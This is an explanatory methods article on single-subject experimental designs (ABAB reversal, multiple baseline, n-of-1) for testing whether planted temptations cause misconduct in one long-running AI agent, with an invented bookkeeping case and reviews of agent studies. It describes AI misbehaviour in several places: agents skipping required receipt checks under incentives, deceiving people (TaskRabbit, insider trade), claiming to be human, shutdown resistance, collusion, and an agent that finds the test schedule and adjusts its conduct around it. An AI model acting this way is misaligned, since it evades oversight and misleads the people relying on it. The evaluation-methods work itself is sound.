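# Reversal and multiple-baseline experiments on a single long-running AI agent

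## The agent run, the planted temptation and the designs

In a reversal design, the researcher switches a condition on and off for a single subject and records whether the behaviour changes with it. In a multiple-baseline design, the researcher introduces the same condition at different times in several tasks, settings or subjects, and need not withdraw it. Behavioural psychologists have used both since the 1960s to find out what controls the behaviour of one pupil or patient. Doctors use a similar design, the n-of-1 trial, in which one patient alternates between a treatment and a comparison, usually in random order.

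The subject here is an AI agent, a language model connected to tools such as a file system, an email account or an accounting program, which works through tasks with little supervision. The condition is a planted temptation, an incentive or opportunity for misconduct that the experimenter deliberately puts into the agent's environment. If the agent behaves worse while the temptation is there, did the temptation cause the change, and can the record of one agent show whether it did?

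Ordinarily, an experimenter would start many copies of the agent, plant the temptation for a randomly chosen half, and compare the two groups' averages. When that is feasible, few designs are better. Single-subject designs are useful when only one run exists or when the question is about that particular run.

### What a run carries forward

An agent run is one continuous period in which an AI system pursues tasks with tools, carrying its context, files and memory forward. The model's trained parameters normally stay the same throughout, but the material the model reads before each step changes, and after a few weeks there is a great deal of it.

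The most immediate part of the run's state is the context window, the text the model can take in at once, which includes its instructions, its recent actions and their results. The window has a limited size, so the surrounding software drops or summarises older text as the run goes on. Many agents also keep a memory store, a set of notes that the agent writes and looks up later. An agent that took a shortcut on day 12 may have recorded it there as the standard way to do the job. Ledgers, drafts and scripts stay on the disk whether or not any note mentions them. The state also includes other people's reactions, which aren't stored on any computer and which no experimenter can reset. A supplier who received an early payment expects the next one early too, and a manager who praised a fast week plans around fast weeks.

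Some runs therefore happen only once. One reason is that forty days of model calls are expensive, and if the agent works with real people, a second run takes another forty days. A stronger reason is that in an open environment the emails, prices and colleagues will differ the second time, which makes the second run a new run under similar conditions rather than a repeat. Sometimes the history itself is the object of study. An investigator who wants to know why this agent began to cut corners after these particular weeks learns little from a fresh copy without that history. If the experimenter can save the agent together with its environment, continuing from the saved copy (a restored branch) solves part of the problem, but the experimenter cannot save and restore the supplier's expectations.

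### One change, and why it proves little

The simplest single-subject experiment has two phases. In the baseline phase, labelled A, researchers measure the behaviour repeatedly without the condition. In phase B, the condition is present and they keep measuring in the same way. For an agent, B is the temptation phase.

*The Single-Case Reporting Guideline In BEhavioural Interventions (SCRIBE) 2016 Statement* (Tate, Perdices and colleagues, 2016), a checklist that specialists agreed for reporting such studies, classes the AB design as only quasi-experimental. Something other than the intervention may have changed at the same moment. *Threats to Internal Validity in Multiple-Baseline Design Variations* (Slocum, Pinkelman and colleagues, 2022) sorts the rival explanations by what each depends on. Maturation covers changes that build up with elapsed time, while testing and session experience covers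 changes that build up with the number of sessions. Coincidental events happen on particular dates.

All of them have counterparts in an agent run. The memory store fills up, and the agent's context accumulates worked examples of the same task. On a particular date, the company closes its books for the month or the provider updates the model without notice. If misconduct rises on the day the temptation appears, and that day is also the last of the month, an AB record cannot separate their effects.

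### Prediction, verification and replication: the pupil Robbie

The standard remedy is to take the condition away and then bring it back, which gives the ABAB design. In an early classroom example, *Effects of teacher attention on study behavior*, Hall, Lund and Jackson (1968) worked with one first-grade and five third-grade pupils who disrupted lessons or dawdled through them. According to the textbook chapter *Single-Subject Research* (Kelemen, Jhangiani and colleagues, 2023), the researchers recorded every ten seconds for 30 minutes whether a pupil was doing schoolwork, which gave 180 checks per pupil per day.

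During the baseline, a boy called Robbie spent 25% of his time on schoolwork and the rest on rubber bands, pocket toys and talking to his neighbours. His teacher then began giving him attention when he was working, with a "good work" or a pat on the shoulder, and his time on schoolwork rose to 71%. It fell when the teacher stopped doing this and rose again when the teacher resumed.

Behaviour analysts describe the argument in three steps, which a Columbia University teaching page, *PC – ABAB Reversal Graph*, groups together as "baseline logic".

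The first step is prediction. If Robbie's record is steady at about 25%, the researcher can predict that it would have stayed there had nothing changed, and the 71% contradicts that prediction. The baseline has to be steady because, if the record were already climbing, the researcher would predict a further climb, and the rise in phase B would not contradict that.

Verification is the return to A. The prediction was about how Robbie would have behaved in those later days without the teacher's attention, which nobody observed. Withdrawing the attention shows again how he behaves without it. If his study time drops back towards its old level, that level was a fair guess at what would have happened. Replication is the second B phase, when the teacher's attention resumes. Athabasca University's online tutorial *Applied Behavior Analysis* explains that an unknown outside cause that happened to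 arrive with the treatment is unlikely also to have left and returned with it.

An ABAB record contains three changes of condition, and the behaviour may or may not change with each one. According to Tate and colleagues, professional guidelines call for the effect to be shown on at least three occasions. An ABAB design has enough changes to meet this standard, but an ABA design has only two. Another methods article, *Single-Case Experimental Designs to Evaluate Novel Technology-Based Health Interventions*, suggests a minimum of five data points in each phase.

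In the textbook account of Robbie's case, the teacher simply stops giving positive attention in the third phase, which would restore the original conditions. The abstract by Hall and colleagues describes a stronger change: for a brief period, pupils received attention only after they had *not* been studying. This difference matters for anyone who wants to copy the design, because reversing the incentive shows very well that attention controls study but is weaker as verification. The new incentive may itself reduce study time, so a low figure no longer shows what an undisturbed baseline would have looked like. With an agent, the equivalent choice is between removing the tempting offer and replacing it with a reward for careful work. In practice, "reversal" covers both, but only removing the offer tests the prediction from the first baseline.

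In the graph of Robbie's results in *Single-Subject Research Designs*, a companion chapter of the same textbook, his study time in the second baseline also falls to a level above that of the first. The chapter describes the graph as an approximation, so the gap can't be used as evidence. But carryover, an effect of an earlier phase on behaviour in a later one, would be expected to produce such a gap.

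### When the behaviour may not come back

A reversal design depends on the behaviour returning to its earlier level once the condition is removed. *Single-Subject Research Designs* gives the example of a pupil who keeps studying after the praise stops. His record would look the same whether the praise had a lasting effect or was never the cause, and his parents had started rewarding good grades in the same week.

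In the multiple-baseline design, the researcher measures several baselines side by side and repeats the test by introducing the condition in one, then later in the next, and so on. Each series is called a tier. The same chapter cites a study by Scott Ross and Robert Horner of an anti-bullying programme in three schools, with two pupils in each school who regularly bullied others. Observers counted each pupil's aggressive acts for ten minutes every day at lunch recess. The schools started the programme after two, four and six weeks, and aggression fell in each school shortly after its start. A holiday or a change in the weather might explain one drop, but such events would have to occur on three different dates to explain all three.

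The tiers can be different subjects, several behaviours of one person, or one behaviour in several settings. The last version suits a single agent run, with different accounts, tasks or sub-agents as the tiers. Slocum and colleagues require the tiers' start points to differ in calendar date, days of baseline and sessions of baseline, with each kind of lag addressing one of their rival explanations. Within each tier, the behaviour should change when the condition is introduced there. Across tiers, behaviour should stay the same in those still in baseline, but this second comparison is only as good as the separation between tiers, and all the tiers in a single agent share one memory.

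### Where the designs come from

The practice of waiting for a steady record before changing anything goes back to Murray Sidman's *Tactics of Scientific Research* (1960), which grew out of laboratory work on individual behaviour. Baer, Wolf and Risley extended the approach to schools and hospitals in *Some current dimensions of applied behavior analysis* (1968; Portuguese translation, 2023). They described the reversal and multiple-baseline techniques as two ways to show believably what caused a change in behaviour. Their article predates the rule of three and gives no fixed number of reversals or baselines. They wrote that how many are enough depends on the audience.

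Baer and colleagues also saw that reversal can fail when a child learns a useful behaviour, because other people soon reward it and it no longer depends on the experimenter's technique. An agent's shortcuts can likewise stop depending on the planted temptation if they please a hurried manager. Baer and colleagues added in a footnote that it can be worth showing how behaviour gets *worse*, since a teacher who knows which of her own habits produce disruption can drop them. An experiment with a planted temptation also shows how behaviour gets worse. Removing the temptation is harmless, so the ethical worry is about planting it, rather than about withdrawing something helpful, as in therapy.

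Medicine developed single-patient trials separately. In *The history and development of N of 1 trials*, Mirza, Punja and colleagues (2017) trace them to an accident in 1676, when a patient of the surgeon Richard Wiseman wore laced stockings for his swollen legs. He was persuaded to stop wearing them, the swelling returned, and he recovered after putting them back on. Guyatt, Sackett and colleagues (1986) introduced the modern form in *Determining Optimal Therapy*, objecting that ordinary trial and error with a single patient is very open to bias. Their first case was a man with badly controlled asthma who took theophylline among other drugs. He alternated between theophylline and a placebo without knowing which he was taking, and kept a symptom diary. He stopped after the second pair of periods because it was clear to him that his symptoms were much worse on theophylline.

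*A clinician's guide for conducting randomized trials in individual patients* describes the design that came out of this work. The patient goes through pairs of periods, one on the active drug and one on a matched placebo, in random order, and neither patient nor doctor knows the order. Tate and colleagues class the n-of-1 trial as a reversal design. It differs from the others mostly in how the time of each switch is chosen. Sidman's followers watch the graph and switch when the data settle, whereas an n-of-1 trial follows a randomly drawn schedule. Stats of 1's *Single-case experimental design vs. N-of-1 designs* (2021), a psychologist's post for readers of both literatures, treats the random schedule as a defining feature. Randomizing also keeps the experimenter from switching, knowingly or not, when the behaviour was about to change anyway.

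Within two years, the McMaster University group behind the 1986 paper had completed 57 such trials and reached a definite answer in 88% of the patients. But it had accepted only treatments that start and stop working quickly, which Mirza and colleagues say suit the design best. Experimenters can't assume that a temptation will stop affecting an agent with a memory once they remove it.

### An invented example: the bookkeeping agent

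The following case and its figures are invented. A company gives an AI agent the job of approving supplier invoices for 40 working days. Company rules require the agent to open the receipt attached to each invoice before approving it. The accounting program does not enforce this rule, so throughout the 40 days the agent can click "approve" without opening the receipt. The program logs which receipts the agent opens.

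The planted temptation is a notice that appears at the top of the work queue on some days. It offers a high place in the company's performance ranking for closing invoices fast. The outcome is the share of each day's approved invoices whose receipts the agent never opened.

| Days | Phase | Notice | Approval without the receipt | Average daily share (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | A, baseline | absent | possible | 4% |
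| 11–20 | B, temptation | present | possible | 22% |
| 21–30 | A, baseline | absent | possible | 6% |
| 31–40 | B, temptation | present | possible | 24% |

The same logic applies here as in Robbie's case. After ten steady days at about 4%, we would expect the share to stay there, but it rises to 22% when the notice arrives. It falls to 6% when the notice is removed and climbs again when the notice returns. If it had stayed at 22% on days 21 to 30, the company would face the same puzzle as with a pupil who keeps studying after the reversal. Either the notice left a lasting habit, perhaps through a line in the memory store, or it never caused the rise.

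A multiple-baseline version would divide the work into three supplier accounts, post the notice in the first on day 11, the second on day 21 and the third on day 31, and leave it up. An n-of-1 version would divide the 40 days into pairs of short periods, with a coin toss deciding which period in each pair has the notice.

The outcome is the share of receipts skipped rather than the number, because an agent in a hurry approves more invoices. If it handles 50 on an ordinary day and 75 on a day with the notice, and skips 4% of the receipts on both, the number of skipped receipts rises from two to three even though the agent is just as careful as before.

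### The incentive changes, the opportunity stays

The column that reads "possible" four times is the most important one in the table. Suppose that on baseline days the accounting program opened each receipt automatically when the agent selected an invoice, and that the experimenter switched this feature off on notice days so that the agent could give in to the temptation. The log would show 0% of receipts skipped in every baseline phase and a higher figure in every temptation phase. The graph would have a clear ABAB pattern, but it would not be evidence that the notice had any effect, because an agent that ignored the offer and had always been inclined to skip a few receipts would produce the same pattern.

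Baer and colleagues describe this mistake in a hospital. A patient seldom dresses himself in the morning, so an attendant dresses him. The researchers then introduce a penalty that applies unless he is dressed within half an hour of waking, and the records show him dressing himself more often. The penalty may have worked, but the attendant, who now has an experiment to run, also gives him the full half hour for the first time. Perhaps the patient would always have dressed himself within 30 minutes if the attendant hadn't stepped in sooner, in which case the baseline measured the attendant's behavior rather than the patient's.

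So the outcome must be possible, and equally easy, in every phase. A baseline of 0% is good evidence if the agent could have skipped receipts but didn't. The baseline must also leave room for an increase, because if the agent already skips every receipt, the notice can't raise the rate.

Some planted temptations, such as a password left in a shared folder, also make the misbehaviour possible. The agent can't use the password when it isn't there, so password use can't be the outcome. The experimenter has to measure something the agent can do in both phases, such as searching for login details that nobody gave it. Actions that the agent can take only once create a related problem later in the run. If it deletes the audit log on day 14, it has no log left to delete, so the absence of deletions from day 21 onwards is not evidence that its behaviour has changed.

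Even with the opportunity held constant, temptation days differ from baseline days in more than the offer, because the queue also contains an extra piece of text. To remove this difference, baseline days can carry a notice of the same length and in the same position about something dull, such as the canteen's opening hours, which serves as the matched placebo does in an n-of-1 trial. The asthma patient could take theophylline without knowing it, but the agent is harder to blind, because an offer works only if the agent reads it, and the agent may then infer that someone put it there as a test. The people who score the agent's behaviour can still work without knowing which days carried the offer.

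## Case reports: what records of single runs show without a control

A case report describes what one subject did, with no comparison planned in advance. Long agent runs suit this kind of report because the software logs nearly everything the agent does. Some authors also explain why the agent changed. Their argument usually has the AB form, in which circumstances change once and do not change back.

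### An agent that ran out of useful ideas

Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, had one agent design a neural network that recognises images over a run of about ten weeks. In each of roughly 100 attempts, the agent made a single change, trained the altered network and compared its accuracy with the best result so far. It kept the change if accuracy had improved, undid it if not, and recorded the outcome in a research log.

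The agent's first attempt raised accuracy on a standard set of small images from 70% to 91%. Accuracy reached 94% after 13 attempts, but progress then slowed. The agent kept only six of its next 29 changes, and the last twelve all failed. The researchers then gave it tools for searching research papers and code repositories. It kept eight of the next 21 changes, and accuracy rose from 95.1% to 96.6%. The share of attempts that altered the network's code, rather than just its settings, rose from 5% in the first 42 attempts to 76% in these 21. Because the underlying model had stayed the same, Safdar and Saadeldin conclude that the wider range of actions ended the plateau.

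This is an AB claim, with a narrow range of actions in A and a wide one in B. The size of the effect depends on where A begins. The agent's success rate was 36% over all 42 early attempts and 38% after the switch, when it kept eight of 21 changes. The improvement appears only if A begins at the plateau, where the success rate was 21%. At that rate, the agent would have kept four or five of the 21 changes.

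The plateau was also the reason for the switch. People tend to intervene when things are going badly, and bad spells often end without help. If each attempt had a constant 21% chance of success, twelve in a row would fail about 6% of the time. That is rare enough to suggest a real slump, but researchers who wait for a slump before intervening will see some recoveries that the intervention did not cause.

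Phase B combined the search tools with permission to edit code, a rule that every idea must cite earlier work or be declared the agent's own, and encouragement to try new mechanisms. Safdar and Saadeldin acknowledge that they can't cleanly credit any one of these. Their paper is also inconsistent about when the agent got permission to edit code. Its summary of the phases lists code editing among the agent's tools from the start, but its list of human interventions has the permission arriving at the switch to B. If the permission was new, the jump from 5% to 76% mostly shows the agent doing what it had not been free to do before. If the agent already had permission, the jump is more interesting because the permission can't explain it.

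Finally, the agent had 42 logged results to learn from by the time of the switch, and it might have turned to a new kind of idea anyway. Its last attempt before the switch was already a code change, one of only two in that phase.

The researchers could have tested most of this with a reversal, withdrawing the tools and the permission for 20 attempts and then restoring them. A drop in the success rate would have been weak evidence, because improvements get harder to find as a network gets better, but a second rise would be hard to explain that way. To find out which part of the package mattered, they would have had to withdraw and restore each part separately. Carryover would also have been a problem, because the agent's log would still have contained the two dozen papers it had cited.

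Later parts of the run count somewhat against the claim. When the agent moved to a much larger image collection, it still had its wide range of actions but kept only two of 18 changes, perhaps because the task was harder. Safdar and Saadeldin describe their findings as observations from one run and offer them for others to test. The record supports little more than that, although they write in their abstract that the wider range of actions "triggered" the recovery.

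### Eighteen runs with nothing to do

How a run would have gone without a change depends partly on how much runs vary on their own. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) started 18 agents, three on each of six models, with no task and told them they could do what they wanted. Every run lasted ten cycles, and the agent's closing note in one cycle became its starting point in the next. The agents had a memory store and could message a human operator.

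Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns. Some agents invented projects and carried them out, some ran experiments on their own behaviour, and others philosophised about their own nature.

| Model | Built projects | Experimented on itself | Philosophised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
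| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Szeider ran Grok 4 three times at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove the deliberate randomness from a model's choice of words. The three runs still all turned out differently, so any one of them would have been a poor guide to the other two.

The rows with a 3 in them are limited evidence that a model behaves the same way in every run. Szeider calls these models deterministic, but a model that built projects in 70% of its runs would do so in three out of three about a third of the time. The paper's activity measures don't show how much a model varies between runs, because they are averages for each model. Grok 4 used its memory store an average of 16 times per run and Opus 38.7 times, but without the spread between runs, a reader can't tell whether 30 uses would be unusual for Grok 4.

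Comparing two groups of three runs doesn't help much either. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026) makes this comparison in one of its checks and reports a p-value of 0.10, meaning that a difference at least this large would have a 10% probability if the condition had no effect. This is the lowest p-value the check could have given, because there are 20 ways to split six runs into two groups of three, and two of those splits, one in each direction, give the largest difference. The study therefore treats the check as exploratory.

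Variation between runs limits what one run can show about a model. It is less of a problem for a claim about the run itself, because an ABAB experiment compares the run with itself, and whatever made it a philosophical run is present in all four phases. But runs also change direction midway. One of the o3 agents spent two cycles reading about ant colonies, three inventing an algorithm, two working on the mathematics, two planning and programming a simulation, and the last finding bugs, though nobody had changed its instructions. If an experimenter had introduced a condition after the seventh cycle, the agent would have moved from theory to programming immediately afterwards, and on an AB graph the move would have looked like an effect of the condition.

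### Project Vend: many changes at once

In a field trial, the customers change too. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the AI company and Andon Labs, which evaluates AI systems, had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the office chat system. Staff talked it into discounts and free items, and it lost money. When an employee questioned offering a staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff, Claudius announced an end to discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. The behaviour had stopped and returned without any reported change in the set-up. An experimenter who was introducing and withdrawing an intervention in phases of two or three days could easily have mistaken this for the intervention's effect.

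The shop did much better in its second phase, but a good deal had changed by then. According to Anthropic's December report on that phase, *Project Vend* (2025), weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

| What changed | How it could have helped by itself |
|---|---|
| Model: Sonnet 3.7, then 4.0, then 4.5 | A more capable shopkeeper |
| Instructions: check prices and delivery times before quoting | Higher, more realistic prices |
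| Tools: customer records, purchase costs always in view, a web browser, payment links | Fewer sales below cost and fewer unpaid orders |
| Colleagues: a "CEO" agent and a merchandise agent | Pressure to meet targets, and a new line of profitable goods |
| Sites: a second machine in San Francisco, then New York and London | More sales and new customers |
| Customers: staff grew tired of pressing for deals | Fewer requests for discounts |

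Anthropic says the compulsory checks were one of the most effective changes. That is plausible, since Claudius did start quoting higher prices, but the profit record can't separate the effect of the checks from the effects of newer models or weary customers. Anthropic also says the phases weren't completely separate, because it kept adjusting the system throughout. The project therefore lacks even a proper AB design, which needs one identifiable moment of change.

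After the CEO agent, Seymour Cash, arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and the CEO approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects that the shop began to make money in spite of the CEO. Anyone who had measured only discounts would have reported a success. An experiment with a planted temptation can mislead in the same way if the agent switches from the kind of misconduct that the experimenter counts to another kind.

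Anthropic later let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try both the first and the second set-up in their own newsroom. This comparison is better in one respect, because these customers had not grown tired of Claudius over months of dealing with it, but the two set-ups still differed in several ways at once. Restoring the original conditions will only get harder in larger trials, such as the shop and café that Andon Labs has moved on to, where agents also recruit the human staff (Fortune, 2026).

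### Apes, anecdotes and missing controls

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute make a broader complaint about research on AI scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people didn't intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) argues that this research repeats the mistakes of attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Researchers collected such moments without asking how often they would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then documented every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and Nim's trainers. On reviewing the videos, he found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it. In one 16-sign "sentence", Nim repeatedly demanded an orange. Terrace also proposed that the animals produced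 signs more or less at random until they got a treat.

Summerfield and colleagues use a well-known story about GPT-4 as a modern example of an anecdote. In the story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots, and pretended to be blind. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

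Summerfield and colleagues illustrate a missing control with a shutdown experiment. Researchers tell a model both to finish a task and to shut itself down, and when it wavers, they report that it resists shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues propose also giving the model equally contradictory instructions about which dessert to recommend. If it wavers just as much, the first result is evidence of confusion about instructions, not of resistance to shutdown. The canteen notice in the bookkeeping example serves the same purpose.

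The critique applies unevenly to the case reports above. Safdar and Saadeldin logged every attempt, including the failures, which is much better than collecting anecdotes, but they had no comparison. Summerfield and colleagues also give no reason to avoid studying a single subject. Terrace's evidence came largely from one chimpanzee, and it was persuasive because his record was complete and he used it to test another explanation.

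The best argument for case reports is that one case is enough to show that something can happen. On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic says that it does not understand what triggered this and is not sure how the agent recovered. The episode still shows that a shopkeeping agent can insist that it is human. Summerfield and colleagues criticise several studies, including one in which a model misled its manager about an insider trade. The paper describes that single scenario as an "existence proof" and draws no conclusion about how likely the behaviour is in practice.

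Summerfield and colleagues accept that anecdotes can draw attention to worst cases, but they compare such evidence to a tennis player calling a good serve out. Only the player's other calls can show whether the player was cheating or made a mistake.

Both sides have a point, but one is asking whether to take precautions and the other is asking what caused the action. If an action could do serious damage the first time, one well-documented case is a good reason to take precautions, provided that the documents show who did what. The TaskRabbit story doesn't meet even that condition. Whether a temptation caused the action depends on what the agent would have done without it, and even a detailed description of the action doesn't show that.

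### No published example so far

Six searches on 5 December 2026, five of a preprint archive and one of the wider web, found no published study that applies a named reversal or multiple-baseline design to one continuous agent run. Such a study may exist under another name. *A Primer on Digital Health N-of-1 Studies and Single-Case Designs* (2026) notes that researchers in fields including business and ecology call such trials "switch-back experiments" or "within-subject" designs.

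Several studies come close to a reversal or multiple-baseline experiment. *Redundancy-as-Masking* (2025) questioned one chatbot over 25 days. For the first ten days the researchers cleared the conversation after every session, then they paused for five days to limit carryover, and for the last ten they kept everything in one continuous conversation. They never went back to clearing it, so this is an AB design, and only its second phase is a continuous run. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025) calls itself a single-case analysis, but it looked for patterns in long chat sessions after the fact and did not switch any condition on or off.

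Other researchers do intervene on a schedule but compare separate runs. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), for example, uses 1,200 independent conversations. In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), experimenters stopped a reward and continued from saved histories. In one test, pairs of agents kept colluding in more than half of the later episodes.

Statisticians are still improving the designs. *Experimental Design When N Equals One* (2026) shows when to switch a condition on and off with only one subject and effects that last for a limited number of periods. *Design-based effect sizes and their synthesis in randomized multiple-baseline experiments* (2026) covers experiments that randomize each starting time.

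## Theory: what must hold for one run to show a cause

The claim that the notice made the bookkeeping agent skip receipts compares what the agent did with what it would have done on a different schedule. The log shows only what the agent did. Statisticians call both the actual and the hypothetical behavior *potential outcomes*, and their notation makes it easier to see which conclusions follow from one run and which need further assumptions.

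### One run and a trillion schedules

Let w_t be 1 if the notice is in the agent's queue on day t, and 0 otherwise. The schedule w = (w_1, …, w_40) is a string of 40 ones and zeros. In the ABAB version, it is ten zeros, ten ones, ten zeros and ten ones. Y_t(w) is the share of receipts that the agent would skip on day t if the experimenter followed schedule w. It is defined for every day and every schedule, including schedules that nobody runs. A causal effect is the difference between the values of Y_t for the same day under two schedules.

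Bojinov and Shephard (2017), in *Time series experiments and causal estimands*, worked out what must hold for an experiment on a single unit to show a cause. They were partly motivated by a hedge fund that had spent a year randomly assigning its orders to human traders or computer programs to learn which traded more cheaply. With two treatments, there are eight possible schedules over three periods and 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, over 40 days, but the experimenter sees the results of only one.

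The notation also requires "notice present" to mean the same thing every time. If the week-three notice offers a place in the ranking and the week-seven notice offers a cash bonus, or if a software fault hides the notice on day 14, then w_t = 1 no longer describes a single condition.

### A moment, a run and a model

"The temptation caused the misconduct" can mean at least three things.

A causal claim about a single run can concern one moment, for example that the agent skipped more receipts on day 15 because the notice was up that day. If Y_15 is the number of receipts skipped on day 15, the effect is the difference between Y_15 with the notice and Y_15 without it, given the first 14 days as they actually were. In an uninterrupted run, the agent goes through day 15 only once, so we can observe only one of the two numbers. Restoring the agent to its state at the end of day 14 and running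 day 15 under the other condition gets us closer to the missing number.

The causal claim can also be about the whole run, for example that the daily effects averaged 18 percentage points over the 40 days. The experimenter can estimate this average well even though no single day's effect can be estimated well. Suppose the experimenter tosses a fair coin each morning to decide whether to post the notice, and suppose that on day 15 the agent would skip 22% of receipts with the notice and 4% without it. On a notice day, Bojinov and Shephard's estimator doubles the observed share of skipped receipts. On any other day, it doubles the share and makes it negative. Day 15 therefore contributes either +44 or −8 points. Both figures are far from the true effect of 18 points, but they are equally likely and their average is 18. Over many days the errors tend to cancel. If the agent's skip rates with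 and without the notice were the same every day, each day's estimate would be 26 points too high or too low, and the average over 40 days would have a standard error of 26/√40, or about four points. Bojinov and Shephard also show how to shrink the errors by first subtracting a forecast based on earlier days.

The third possibility is a claim about the model's disposition, for example that this model cuts corners when someone offers it a place in a ranking. Such a claim describes an average over many runs, with different employers, tasks and memories. One run can stand in for all of them only if the effect is the same in each. Piccininni, Stensrud and colleagues (2024), in *Causal inference for N-of-1 trials*, call the equivalent assumption about patients unrealistic. They reanalysed two single-person trials of the same acne gel. Each participant alternated two days without the gel and two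 days with it for 16 days, and raters scored photographs of the skin from 0 (clear) to 1 (covered). For one participant, the gel lowered the score by 0.094 (95% confidence interval for the change −0.148 to −0.040). For the other, the score was 0.081 higher with the gel (−0.013 to 0.175). The two intervals don't overlap, so even a good estimate for one participant would have predicted the other's result poorly.

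| Claim | Comparison | Can one uninterrupted run support it? |
|---|---|---|
| A moment: the notice raised the share on day 15 | Day 15 with and without the notice, same first 14 days | Only if the agent's behaviour is otherwise perfectly constant |
| The run: the notice raised the share by 18 points on average | The same comparison, averaged over all 40 days | Yes, with a random schedule |
| The model: it skips more receipts when offered a ranking | The average effect over many different runs | Only if every run has the same effect |

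In the run-level claim, each day's effect is relative to the history that the coin tosses happened to produce. If the coin came up "notice" on most of the early days, the average describes an agent that had seen a lot of notices, and another sequence of tosses would have defined a slightly different quantity. Bojinov and Shephard accept this because otherwise they would have to assume much more about how the past affects the present.

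### Non-anticipation

As defined so far, the agent's behaviour on day 20 may depend on the whole schedule, including days 21 to 40. Non-anticipation rules this out:

Y_t(w) = Y_t(w′) whenever w and w′ agree on days 1 to t.

For the bookkeeping agent, the share on day 20 must be the same whether the experimenter takes the notice down on day 21 or leaves it up. *Minimax designs for causal effects in temporal experiments with treatment habituation* (Basse, Ding and Toulis, 2020) states this as an assumption and warns that it can fail when the subjects know which treatments are coming. Bojinov and Shephard build it into their notation by letting Y_t depend only on w_1 to w_t. Confusingly, they use "non-anticipation" for a different condition, that the experimenter must not decide when to post the notice based on how the agent is going to behave. An experimenter who posts the notice on day 31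 because they know difficult invoices will arrive that day breaks this second condition.

Suppose the notices for the whole ABAB run are in a shared folder as dated files, and the agent finds them on day 24 while looking for a receipt. It learns that the ranking offer returns on day 31. Fast work on days 29 and 30 earns it nothing, so it saves the easy invoices for later and spends those two days on the awkward ones, opening every receipt. The share of skipped receipts drops from 4% to 0% because of a notice that hasn't taken effect yet. The agent therefore looks more honest in the second baseline than it would have if no notice were coming, and the comparison with days 31 to 40 overstates the offer's effect. If the agent instead started practising its shortcuts on day 29, the comparison would understate the effect.

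An agent can also learn the schedule from experience. The notice appears on day 11 and comes down on day 21, so by then the agent might record in its memory store that the notice changes every ten days, and expect it back on day 31. Non-anticipation still holds, because the agent would behave the same way on day 29 if the experimenter had secretly cancelled the last phase. The expectation is an effect of the earlier phases, which makes it carryover. But in a strictly alternating schedule the same past always comes with the same future, so the experimenter can't use the data to separate carryover from anticipation. Tossing a coin each morning to decide whether the notice is shown that day removes the pattern and leaves no list of future dates for the agent to find.

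### The carryover horizon

Non-anticipation limits how the future can affect the present. The carryover horizon, m, does the same for the past:

Y_t(w) = Y_t(w′) whenever w and w′ agree on days t − m to t.

If m is 0, the share on a given day depends only on whether the notice was up that day. If m is 2, the share on day 24 depends only on whether the notice was up on each of days 22, 23 and 24. Each day then has at most eight potential outcomes, rather than a trillion.

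In the invented ABAB record, the agent skipped an average of 4% of receipts in the first baseline and 6% in the second. With a horizon of two days, the notice removed after day 20 can still affect days 21 and 22, but not days 23 to 30. The 6% average could come from two days at 14% followed by eight at 4%, or from ten days at 6%, which would suggest that something had lasted through the whole phase. The experimenter needs the daily figures to tell these two patterns apart.

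When an agent has a memory, the effects of a treatment can easily last as long as the run. If the agent writes on day 12 that invoices from regular suppliers don't need checking, it can still read that note on day 40. Piccininni and colleagues give the example of comparing two vaccines in one patient. If the first gives lifelong immunity, we can't learn from that patient what the second would have done.

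The usual remedy for carryover in medicine is a washout, a gap between treatments when any measurements taken are left out of the analysis. Piccininni and colleagues show that a simple comparison of averages works if the gap is at least as long as the carryover horizon. Waiting gives a drug time to leave the body, but it doesn't remove a note from an agent's memory store. The experimenter could delete the note, but that would remove part of the history that made this run worth studying.

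Piccininni and colleagues also offer a method that handles long carryover. It allows a treatment to affect every later outcome, as long as the effect passes one step at a time through variables the researcher measures. For instance, yesterday's acne may affect today's, and today's may affect tomorrow's. The rules that link one step to the next must stay the same, and the schedule must include each condition at least twice in a row. The researcher estimates those rules from the record and uses them to simulate two histories, one with constant treatment and one with none.

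This method suits a software agent in that an experimenter can read its entire memory store every evening, which a doctor cannot do with a patient's memory. But it needs a lot of data, because the experimenter has to learn how the agent behaves under each combination of notice, memory and recent conduct, and a memory store with several hundred lines may never be in the same state twice. The experimenter would have to reduce the store to something like whether it contains a note recommending the shortcut. If some other line also matters, the effect has a route that the experimenter hasn't measured, and the method can give the wrong answer.

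### Every day, never, or just once

A company that is deciding whether to keep a ranking scheme permanently wants to know the total effect. For day 40, this is

Y_40(1, 1, …, 1) − Y_40(0, 0, …, 0),

the difference between an agent that has seen the notice on all 40 days and one that has never seen it. The coin-toss average answers another question, which is how much today's notice adds for an agent with a mixed history. The two answers agree if earlier notices have no effect. Otherwise they can be far apart.

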